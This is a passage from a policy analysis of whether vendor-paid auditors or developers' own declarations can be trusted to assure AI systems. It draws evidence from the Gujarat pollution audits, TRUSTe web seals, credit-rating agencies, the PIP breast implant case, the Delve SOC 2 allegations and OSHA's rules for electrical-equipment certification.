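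AI developers have many opportunities to do this. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give assessors access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer that can change the scope or withhold the results may not even need a second assessor.

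### Why reputation may be weaker in AI

The reputation argument holds only if the assessor has many clients and people notice its failures. The certifier in the earlier example has $500,000 at stake from each client. If it faces no fine but would lose every other client if one false pass came to light, honesty pays when the number of other clients multiplied by the chance of discovery is more than one. The certifier therefore needs more than 20 other clients if the chance of discovery is 5%, or more than five if it is 20%.

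A certifier of hiring software might well have that many clients, but an auditor of frontier developers probably would not. Six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that worked for all of them would have five other clients to lose. If all six paid it equally, honesty would only break even at a 20% chance of discovery. If one developer supplied half of the auditor's income, losing the other five would cost it no more than losing that one, so honesty would break even only if discovery were certain.

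A large consultancy has more reason to be honest, because its many clients outside AI might leave after a scandal. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its credibility and collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But Bolton and colleagues observe that nothing similar happened to the rating agencies after the financial crisis, so exposure does not always ruin an assessor.

The harder problem is that a false certificate may never be discovered. Strausz assumes that buyers always find out, which is reasonable for a product that visibly breaks. Some AI failures are just as visible. If a chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours, somebody will soon complain. Bias in hiring seldom comes to light that way, and a serious weakness in a frontier model might cause no harm for years and then cause a great deal. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the certifier in the example needs more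 than 100 other clients, or a penalty of over $50 million, for honesty to be more profitable.

Even a visible failure may not show that the assessor was dishonest. In their ratings model, Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they call a "somewhat extreme assumption". If a certified AI system later does harm, the assessor can often reply, perhaps truthfully, that its tests were sound when it ran them, that the system has changed since, or that the fault lay outside the scope of the assessment.

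Strausz thinks certifiers generally resist capture, and his evidence is that documented cases are rare. That evidence is weak, since an undetected false pass never becomes a documented case. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked for false passes by repeating auditors' pollution readings in the Indian state of Gujarat, and found them in 29% of audits.

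### Bias that the assessor does not notice

This section has so far assumed that the assessor knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Psychologists doubt that most bad audits happen this way. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that bias usually enters earlier, while auditors are forming their judgement, and that they don't notice it.

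Their main evidence came from experiments about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same documents and predicted what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did. The gap remained when the researchers paid participants for accuracy or had them write an essay arguing the other side's case. Participants who had learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The gap shrank when the researchers assigned roles only after participants had read the documents.

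Several features of an audit should make the bias worse. The auditor knows the client's staff, who would suffer at once from a bad report, but cannot name the people whom a false pass would harm later. Accounting rules also leave room for interpretation, and AI requirements often leave more. An assessor who must decide whether a vendor has dealt "appropriately" with a risk can favour the client without writing anything it believes to be false. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual build-up of such pressures "moral seduction", and think that most professionals who give in to it do not realise they have.

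In a later test, researchers gave 139 real auditors five ambiguous accounting cases, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*. Half were asked to imagine that the audited company had hired them, and half that a company doing business with it had. Those who imagined working for the audited company were 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports other experiments in which people's private judgements shifted along with their public ones, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they seem to have believed what they said.

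If this is right, large penalties may work less well than hoped, because an auditor who sincerely thinks the client has passed won't feel threatened by a fine for lying, especially one that is unlikely and years away. But "impossibility" is too strong a word, because the auditors' cases were deliberately ambiguous and a shift in the average doesn't mean every judgement was wrong. Incentives can also work on sincere people, by making them check more carefully or by determining who their client is. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues got more truthful reports by changing how auditors were appointed, paid and checked, all at the same time.

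The lawsuit experiments also suggest an easy precaution for AI testing. Where possible, scorers should grade a system's answers before they learn whose system it is.

### What the company gains by judging itself

Moore and Tetlock argue that independence is the only justification for outside auditors, because without it they would repeat the work of a firm's internal auditors. This point is useful, although outsiders may also bring skills that a small vendor lacks. If the honesty condition fails for the outside assessor, a buyer should compare the assessor's condition with the vendor's own.

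The vendor usually has more to gain from a false pass than the certifier does. Suppose the ranking software makes $3 million of profit a year, and the vendor would have to stop selling it for a year to remove the bias. A false pass would save the vendor that $3 million, six times what the certifier has at stake. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $15 million to make an honest declaration more profitable than a false one.

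The vendor also has more to lose than the certifier, because its customers and the applicants they reject may sue it, and its own name is on the product. Unlike the certifier, it also saves money by finding a fault early, before it appears in a hundred customers' offices. Outsiders can therefore rely on the vendor more to look for faults than to disclose them, since it may test its software thoroughly and still publish a misleading account of the results.

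Strausz's model gives some support to letting sellers vouch for themselves. An outside certifier has an advantage in the model because it collects future profits from many sellers but can take a bribe from only one at a time. Sellers who rarely come to market have little future business to protect, so they gain from hiring a certifier. But a seller that trades in every period can sustain its own reputation more easily than the certifier can. If inspection is free and bribes keep their full value, the certifier has the advantage only when three or more sellers take turns. Frontier developers sell continuously, so their own reputations may discipline them at least as well as an auditor's would for faults that customers notice, though neither reputation does much about hidden faults.

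An outsider can make a more believable statement than the vendor can, so a vendor can gain by pretending that a statement is independent. In 2002 Sony Pictures paid a $325,000 fine for inventing reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper. Strausz notes that the authorities objected only to the studio's claim that somebody independent had praised its films, not to the studio praising them itself.

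Liability may also work better on the company than on its assessor. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston modelled organisations that sometimes gain by lying and need certifiers to make their statements believable. Making the organisation liable for false statements strongly deterred lying and increased outsiders' trust. Making certifiers more liable reduced trust where organisations would buy certification at almost any price. A law that requires a certificate creates that kind of demand, so a regulator should not assume that heavier fines on certifiers will make certificates more trustworthy.

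Liability could also change the comparison between declarations and certificates. The figure of 70% true declarations holds only if all 30 vendors with non-compliant systems claim to comply. If half of them made no claim for fear of a lawsuit, 70 of the remaining 85 declarations would be true, or about 82%. That is higher than the lenient assessor's 74% but well below the strict assessor's 92%.

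## What paid certifiers have done in other industries

A false pass usually looks the same as a true one, so researchers can rarely count false passes. Duflo and colleagues did so at factories in Gujarat by sending other people to repeat the assessors' measurements. They also changed the assessors' incentives at about half of the factories and measured the effect, so their study is probably the best evidence on paid assessors in any industry.

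### The Gujarat experiment

The High Court of Gujarat created an audit system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor made three visits, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

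The audit system had strict rules and severe penalties for inaccurate reports, but auditors were unlikely to be caught because the regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Each audit team needed four people with specified technical degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification and have its reports for other clients declared void.

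Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price should have raised suspicion, because it meant auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Under this system, auditors reported about 85% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. When staff from engineering colleges repeated the measurements, only 56% were. The auditors had falsely passed 29% of all readings, which was about a third of their passes and roughly two thirds of the readings that should have failed.

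The false readings also clustered just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. A regulator who collected bias scores from many AI vendors could look for similar bunching around the pass mark. Bunching alone wouldn't prove fraud, because an honest vendor might improve its product just enough to pass. The researchers could rule out that explanation in Gujarat only because they had the repeat readings.

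The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
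- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be checked.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, and about nine in ten passes were true. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

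About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers think the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

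Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. Under the White House accord, the audited company's own board committee would be responsible for acting on the findings.

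### Why nobody knows which part of the reform worked

The researchers applied the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each change separately. A regulator therefore can't tell from the experiment whether either random assignment or back-checks alone would have achieved most of the improvement.

The effects of higher pay, checks on auditors' work and random assignment probably depend on one another. If a regulator raised auditors' pay but never checked their work, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. If it checked their work but let factories choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. If it assigned auditors at random but let their fee fall below the cost of the measurements, they would still have to skip some.

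The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also seemed to become more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

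Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, mainly from lower pollution. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

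Gujarat's 29% is not an estimate of the false-pass rate in AI assurance. Its audit market, where auditors charged less than the work cost, may be unusually bad. Pollution is also easier to back-check than most properties of an AI system, because a second team can measure the same chemical at the same outlet with the same equipment. A second assessor could repeat a bias test on the ranking software if the vendor had kept the same version and data, but a judgement that the vendor's risk management was adequate would be much harder to back-check.

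### Web seals that attracted the wrong sites

A certifier can mislead buyers without falsifying anything if its requirements are easy to meet and the companies that most need to look trustworthy are the most eager to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) looked for it among websites that displayed privacy seals.

Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for the best-known seal. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited websites and compared TRUSTe's list of members with results from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with software. The software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads on isolated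 virtual computers to check for spyware.

SiteAdvisor judged 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. A visitor who knew only that a site had the seal should therefore have trusted it slightly less than a site without one. A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, and here untrustworthy sites were about twice as likely to have it.

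The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and when he allowed for popularity and type of site. He checked this in case certified sites were more complicated and so had more ways to fail. Sites certified in the early years also looked better than those certified later. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. But Edelman had to judge earlier members by how they behaved later, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

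TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, since it earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused. By one count that Edelman cites, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe's own reports covered 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. This second objection has some force, because TRUSTe's seal covered a site's privacy practices and its requirements did not restrict software downloads or the amount of email a site could send. A site could therefore have met every TRUSTe requirement and still failed SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman disclosed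 that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

But a visitor who saw the seal on a download page would probably not have known that it didn't cover the download. TRUSTe's refusal rate doesn't rebut the criticism either, because it doesn't show how many of the 88% that passed were bad sites.

TRUSTe also responded about four certified sites that Edelman had criticised by name. It said that two had left the programme, a third had appeared on its list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two former members had held certificates for at least 8 and 13 months, with bad practices throughout. Carolyn Hodge, defending TRUSTe in the comments on its blog, wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A certifier can reasonably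 choose to reform its clients, but customers will probably take the seal to mean that the reform has already happened.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine's, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected from the rate among other sites, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, certified sites appeared less trustworthy than others, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. BBBOnLine's process was more demanding than TRUSTe's, which relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an American business association that handles customer complaints, and have a satisfactory record there.

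The extra checks made BBBOnLine slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. It had issued 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants. A strict AI certifier could face the same problem if vendors can get a quicker seal elsewhere and buyers don't distinguish between the two seals.

### What happens when the assessed party pays

Credit-rating agencies once changed who paid them while much else stayed the same. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

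While investors were paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency would have more to gain from leniency. This pattern is hard to explain without the conflict of interest, although the rise alone could mean that S&P had previously been too harsh.

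Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, and found a larger gap when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex investments more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, so the agency seems to have had the knowledge to rate them more accurately than it did.

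Competition can add to the pressure on certifiers to pass their customers. In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions and decide whether cars pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

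The state limited what garages could charge for the test, so they had little room to compete on price but could compete on leniency. Objective measurement did not prevent this, since a mechanic can, for example, attach the testing equipment to a cleaner car. Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors to garages at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods may explain part of the result. The result is still a warning for a regulator who hopes that having many AI certifiers will keep standards high.

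Clothing brands and other large buyers often want outside auditors to check whether the factories that supply them use child labour, underpay workers or ignore safety rules. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does, so the two arrangements can be compared. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

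Audit teams also reported fewer violations when one of their members had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. The researchers did not know how many violations each factory had, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. But the finding about returning auditors fits the psychologists' argument that familiarity biases judgement. It also suggests that rotating audit firms, as Gujarat required, may be less useful than rotating individual auditors.

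In these three industries, the client's money or business influenced assessments but did not fully determine them. Rating agencies still gave bad ratings, garages still failed cars, and factory auditors still reported violations after the assessed party had paid. A buyer should therefore treat a certificate from a vendor-paid assessor as weaker evidence than it appears, but still as evidence.

### The PIP breast implants

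The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade gel. The implants carried the CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, was the notified body.

TÜV Rheinland approved the quality management system of the breast implant maker PIP and inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced each visit beforehand and did not examine PIP's business records or test the implants. PIP concealed its use of industrial silicone from the inspectors. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

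TÜV Rheinland said it was also a victim of the fraud and had done what the law required. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a German patient's case, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But it did have to take all the necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim.

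Other cases went less well for the certifier. In 2020 the same German court held, in a case brought by a health insurer, that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. In the honesty condition, a penalty that may arrive a decade later and depends on the country counts for much less than its full amount.

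The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples. The case is still relevant to the AI Act because notified bodies for AI will also examine management systems and technical documentation. A vendor could show the assessor one version of its model and sell another, much as PIP showed inspectors one gel and used another. An assessor would need to compare the version it tested with the version that customers use.

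### Evidence in favour of certification

Certification of management systems has a better record than PIP suggests. ISO 14001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company normally hires and pays the certifier, and the standard sets no limits on results such as emissions.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

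This is evidence that a client-pays scheme can accompany better results. It is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiment because facilities chose whether to take part, and statistical corrections may miss some differences between those that did and those that didn't. The government also regulated the facilities, and outsiders could use their emissions reports. Finally, a certified facility gets both a new management system and an outside auditor, so the study can't isolate the auditor's contribution.

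Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

Growth doesn't prove that the certificates were accurate, however. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, also found that American manufacturing facilities grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not account for the faster growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers, so buyers evidently valued the certificate as a signal. They may have been right to, since well-run companies might find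 it easier to get certified. But an AI vendor could also gain customers from a certificate without improving its product.

Product testing has the longest history. Insurers backed the founding of UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, in Chicago in the 1890s because they had to pay for fires that electrical equipment caused. UL tests samples of a product against a published standard, and its inspectors make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the manufacturer is still making the same product. Manufacturers pay for the tests and inspections. The US workplace-safety agency recognises UL and competing laboratories as certifiers of certain equipment, and audits them.

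UL's survival for more than a century suggests that a certifier can charge the companies it assesses and keep its reputation. We can't tell from this how many fires UL has prevented, because wiring codes, better materials and lawsuits have also made appliances safer. UL also had two advantages that an AI certifier may lack: investigators can trace a fire to a faulty toaster, and insurers lose money on such fires.

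### The allegations about Delve

A dispute that began in 2026 concerns SOC 2 reports, which buyers of AI products often see. In these reports, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as data security. A "Type II" report covers whether those controls worked over a period, often several months. SOC 2 reports do not assess whether an AI model is accurate or fair.

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and for certification to ISO 27001, an information-security standard. In a Substack post titled *Delve*, a former client using the name DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of giving clients fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms approved them without independent checks. According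 to the post, over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms.

Delve denies this. It wrote in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue compliance reports and only helps customers meet the requirements. It later added that independent, licensed audit firms issue the reports and certificates, and that it does not fake evidence. It also said that the post relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context" and that every compliance platform provides policy templates as standard. Delve says its customers can choose their own auditors.

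Some of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by a cybersecurity research company, describes an analysis that found nearly identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports had word-for-word identical auditor conclusions, including a missing word in one sentence.

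Auditors who did the work could still have produced identically worded reports, because accountants use standard language for their opinions and a shared template would copy its mistakes into every report. The allegation that auditors' conclusions existed before the observation period had ended is more serious, because using a template would not justify a finding about months that hadn't happened yet. An investigator could test that allegation by comparing the dates on drafts with the audit periods, and could check the claim about board minutes by asking directors at a sample of clients whether the meetings took place.

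The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the accelerator that had backed it. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". The founders also called the posts accusing the company a coordinated smear campaign and a cyberattack by a malicious actor. Y Combinator's break with Delve does not establish whether the audits of Delve's clients were sound, so the allegations remain unproven.

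Whatever the truth about Delve, the business model creates a risk that the honesty condition misses if it covers only the vendor and the auditor. A preparation platform can send an auditor hundreds of clients, so an auditor that fails one client might lose the platform's referrals as well as that client's fee. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that accountants' independence could be questioned if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the platform that refers clients to them promises favourable results. The Journal also reports that the American accountants' professional body has issued guidance to help peer reviewers, who inspect other firms' work, identify risks in SOC 2 audits.

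Buyers may be able to notice some warning signs. DeepDelver alleges that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour security test included. If that is accurate, a customer might reasonably have wondered how $6,000 covered so much skilled work, just as someone might have wondered about the cheap audits in Gujarat. IANS recommends that buyers ask whether the auditor designed its own tests and whether it has a business relationship with the platform.

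### What the better schemes had in common

Companies have paid for their own certification under both good and bad schemes. ISO 14001 certificates and UL tests have fairly good records, while TRUSTe seals and the old Gujarat audits have poor ones. A bad scheme can also have qualified auditors and harsh penalties on paper, as Gujarat's did before the reform.

A more promising difference is whether anyone besides the certifier and its client could discover a false pass in time to act on it. In the reformed Gujarat system, a college might repeat the reading within two weeks. UL's inspectors visit factories unannounced, and a dangerous appliance may start a fire that an insurer has to pay for. American regulators collected emissions data on facilities whether or not they had an ISO 14001 certificate. By contrast, nobody routinely repeated TRUSTe's reviews, and PIP knew when its inspectors were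 coming.

The assessors in the better schemes also looked more directly at what buyers cared about. UL tests the appliance, and Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure the pollution. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's management system, but patients needed to know what was in the implant. ISO 14001 is a partial exception. Its certifiers examine management, but emissions still fell, perhaps because the facilities were already accountable to a regulator for them.

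Someone who would suffer from a false pass often also had a part in the arrangement. Insurers helped to found UL, and factory auditors reported more violations when the brand paid. This pattern comes from a handful of very different industries, and only Gujarat tested a reform by experiment, so a regulator should give the pattern less weight than the Gujarat result. Still, it suggests that outside AI certification is most likely to work when the assessor runs a repeatable bias test on the version of the ranking software that employers use, and somebody else sometimes repeats the test. That assessor would be much like Gujarat's reformed auditors, while one who reads the vendor's policies on an announced visit would be closer to PIP's inspectors.

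## What self-regulation has done in other industries and at AI companies

Paid certifiers have approved polluting factories, untrustworthy websites and dangerous implants, but buyers who disregard certificates usually have to rely on the maker's own claims. Electrical goods allow a rough comparison between outside certification and self-declaration. In Europe, makers of kettles and hairdryers mostly declare their own products safe, while in the United States an outside laboratory usually certifies them.

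### Electrical goods with and without a certificate

The International Federation of Inspection Agencies (IFIA), a trade body for certifiers, commissioned a survey of small household appliances on sale in America and Europe between 2014 and 2016. IFIA (2018) reported in comments to NIST that 17% of self-declared products had safety-critical failures, meaning a high risk of fire or permanent injury, compared with less than 1% of certified products.

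IFIA's members sell certification, so they had a reason to want this result, but the sample is a bigger problem. Most of the self-declared appliances came from Europe and most of the certified ones from the United States, so the two groups may also have differed in price, brand and the kind of shop that sold them. Careful makers may also be more likely to seek certification. If makers with a 1% failure rate all bought certificates and makers with a 17% failure rate all signed declarations, IFIA's survey would have found the same difference even if the certifiers tested nothing.

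In 2022, IFIA's successor, the TIC Council, ran another survey, for which certifiers' employees bought self-declared products. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), they chose the products at random from shops in seven EU countries, and a laboratory with no ties to the TIC Council tested them. One buyer, Wennersten (2023) of the certifier Intertek, bought 20 of the products in four shops in northern Stockholm. Of 120 products, 85 failed, and 28 of those were dangerous. The survey shows that many self-declarations are wrong, but it included no certified products, so it doesn't show how much a certifier would have helped.

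Government checks also find many faulty goods. More than one in four electrical appliances failed official Swiss checks (Swissinfo, *More than one in four electrical appliances fail Swiss safety checks*). In *Product safety baseline compliance research*, a study from 2021 and 2022 by the British regulator OPSS, 360 of the 700 products met every requirement. Some of the others only had faulty labels. Neither figure separates self-declared goods from certified ones.

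Goods that need outside approval fail as well. EU law requires a notified body to approve the design of a gas appliance before anyone sells it. When authorities in 13 countries bought gas appliances for testing, 54 failed, according to the European Commission's *Two thirds gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026). Of these, 23 had missing papers or markings. The other 31, or 42% of all the samples, performed badly, and the most common fault was poor safety at high temperatures, mainly in camping cookers. Authorities tend to test the kinds of product they already suspect, and some sellers may have skipped the approval, so 42% isn't the failure rate of approved appliances. But the legal duty to use an outside assessor didn't keep bad cookers out of the shops.

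### Why OSHA refused to accept makers' declarations

America's workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires employers to use electrical equipment certified by UL or another recognised laboratory. The laboratory then inspects each factory that makes the equipment, typically two to four times a year. In 2008 the European Commission formally asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations instead.

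BusinessEurope (2009), a lobby group for European companies, supported a review and called the American procedures burdensome. The American electrical manufacturers' association wrote on behalf of a coalition of 18 organisations that took the other side, according to Plant Engineering's *Coalition addresses OSHA product-approval process*. Although manufacturers pay the laboratories' fees, they may have valued the certificates or the obstacle that certification posed to foreign rivals.

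OSHA rejected the European Commission's request and explained why in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). It had received no valid statistics on the safety of self-declared equipment, and commenters agreed that no European or American data could distinguish the safety record of products approved by third parties from that of other products.

OSHA compared U.S. and European injuries from electrical equipment in 2005. In the United States, such equipment injured about 0.46 of every 100,000 private-sector workers badly enough to keep them off work for three days or more. The nearest European figure was 0.87, even using the EU workforce estimate that gave Europe the lowest rate. But the two sets of statistics came from different kinds of records and used different categories, and neither counted injuries from products that broke the rules.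 OSHA took them only as a reason for caution.

OSHA gave more weight to tests by European authorities. Of 226 portable lamps, 162 failed a technical requirement and 74 had serious hazards. Of 210 extension-cord sets, only about one in six met all the rules, and about 58% were unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or recall. The Commission objected that the authorities had picked products with a history of problems. OSHA answered that this missed the point, because a large number of dangerous products had reached shops on the basis of a declaration.

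UL reported that between 14% and 45% of products, depending on the industry, failed when manufacturers first submitted them. It inferred that at least a fifth would have gone on sale with faults if it had not checked them. The Commission replied that these were prototypes, and that a manufacturer working under self-declaration would also test and correct its designs. OSHA saw no evidence that manufacturers would do this as reliably as the laboratories. The Commission's objection is still a good one, because manufacturers that couldn't send their prototypes to UL would presumably have caught some of the faults UL found.

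The same reasoning applies to AI. If an outside evaluator finds ten weaknesses in a model before release, only those the developer would have missed or ignored count as the evaluator's contribution.

OSHA's decision partly reflects who had the burden of proof. American law requires OSHA's safety rules to give workers "a high degree of protection", so supporters of declarations had to show that they were safe enough. OSHA might also have struggled to prove that certification was better, if the law had required that instead. OSHA also believed it could not order recalls or ban products, and declarations work badly unless somebody can. According to IFIA, OSHA estimated that policing declarations would cost it about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for overseeing the laboratories. Manufacturers pay most of the cost of certification, while taxpayers pay for catching false declarations.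 The EU has chosen declarations for most high-risk AI, so its authorities will need money to check them.

Commenters pointed out that American carmakers certify their own cars. OSHA thought cars were different from electrical goods because a few large, well-known companies make most cars and a recall is very expensive, while many small firms make electrical goods, often abroad, and frequently enter and leave the market. On this reasoning, self-certification suits frontier developers better than the hundreds of small vendors that might sell hiring software. But carmakers also face a regulator that can sue to stop the sale of an unsafe car, and American AI developers have no such regulator yet.

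### Toys in Europe and the United States

Rules for toys took the opposite approach from rules for cars. After American companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them because of lead paint, Congress passed a law requiring outside tests of children's products. Only laboratories accepted by the CPSC, the US consumer-safety regulator, may do these tests. For most other consumer goods, a manufacturer may use its own laboratory, as the CPSC's *General Use Products Certification and Testing* explains. In the EU, toymakers can usually still assess their own products.

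The published figures don't show whether fewer American toys are dangerous. Agence Europe's *European toy industry concerned about danger of products imported from third countries* reported that about 80% of roughly 100 toys from online marketplaces failed EU safety standards. Toy Industries of Europe, which represents established toymakers, bought those toys and chose unbranded or little-known ones from outside traders. IFIA quotes a European Commission figure of 32% for toys that authorities inspected. The American rule also came with stricter limits on lead, so even a clear fall in poisonings would not show how much the outside tests contributed.

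The American rule still has to be enforced. Officials at US ports scan children's products for lead with handheld devices and check importers' papers for evidence of laboratory tests, according to GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026). In May 2026 the regulator also began a campaign against counterfeit certification marks, announced in CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels* (2026). A trader who would lie on a declaration may be just as willing to forge a certification mark, so an employer who sees a certifier's logo on a vendor's website should check the certificate in the certifier's own records.

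### Responsible Care

Frontier AI companies often propose to regulate themselves through an industry body. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerge in industries that the public and government see as unsafe or untrustworthy. The American chemical industry was one of them. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans thought well of chemical companies.

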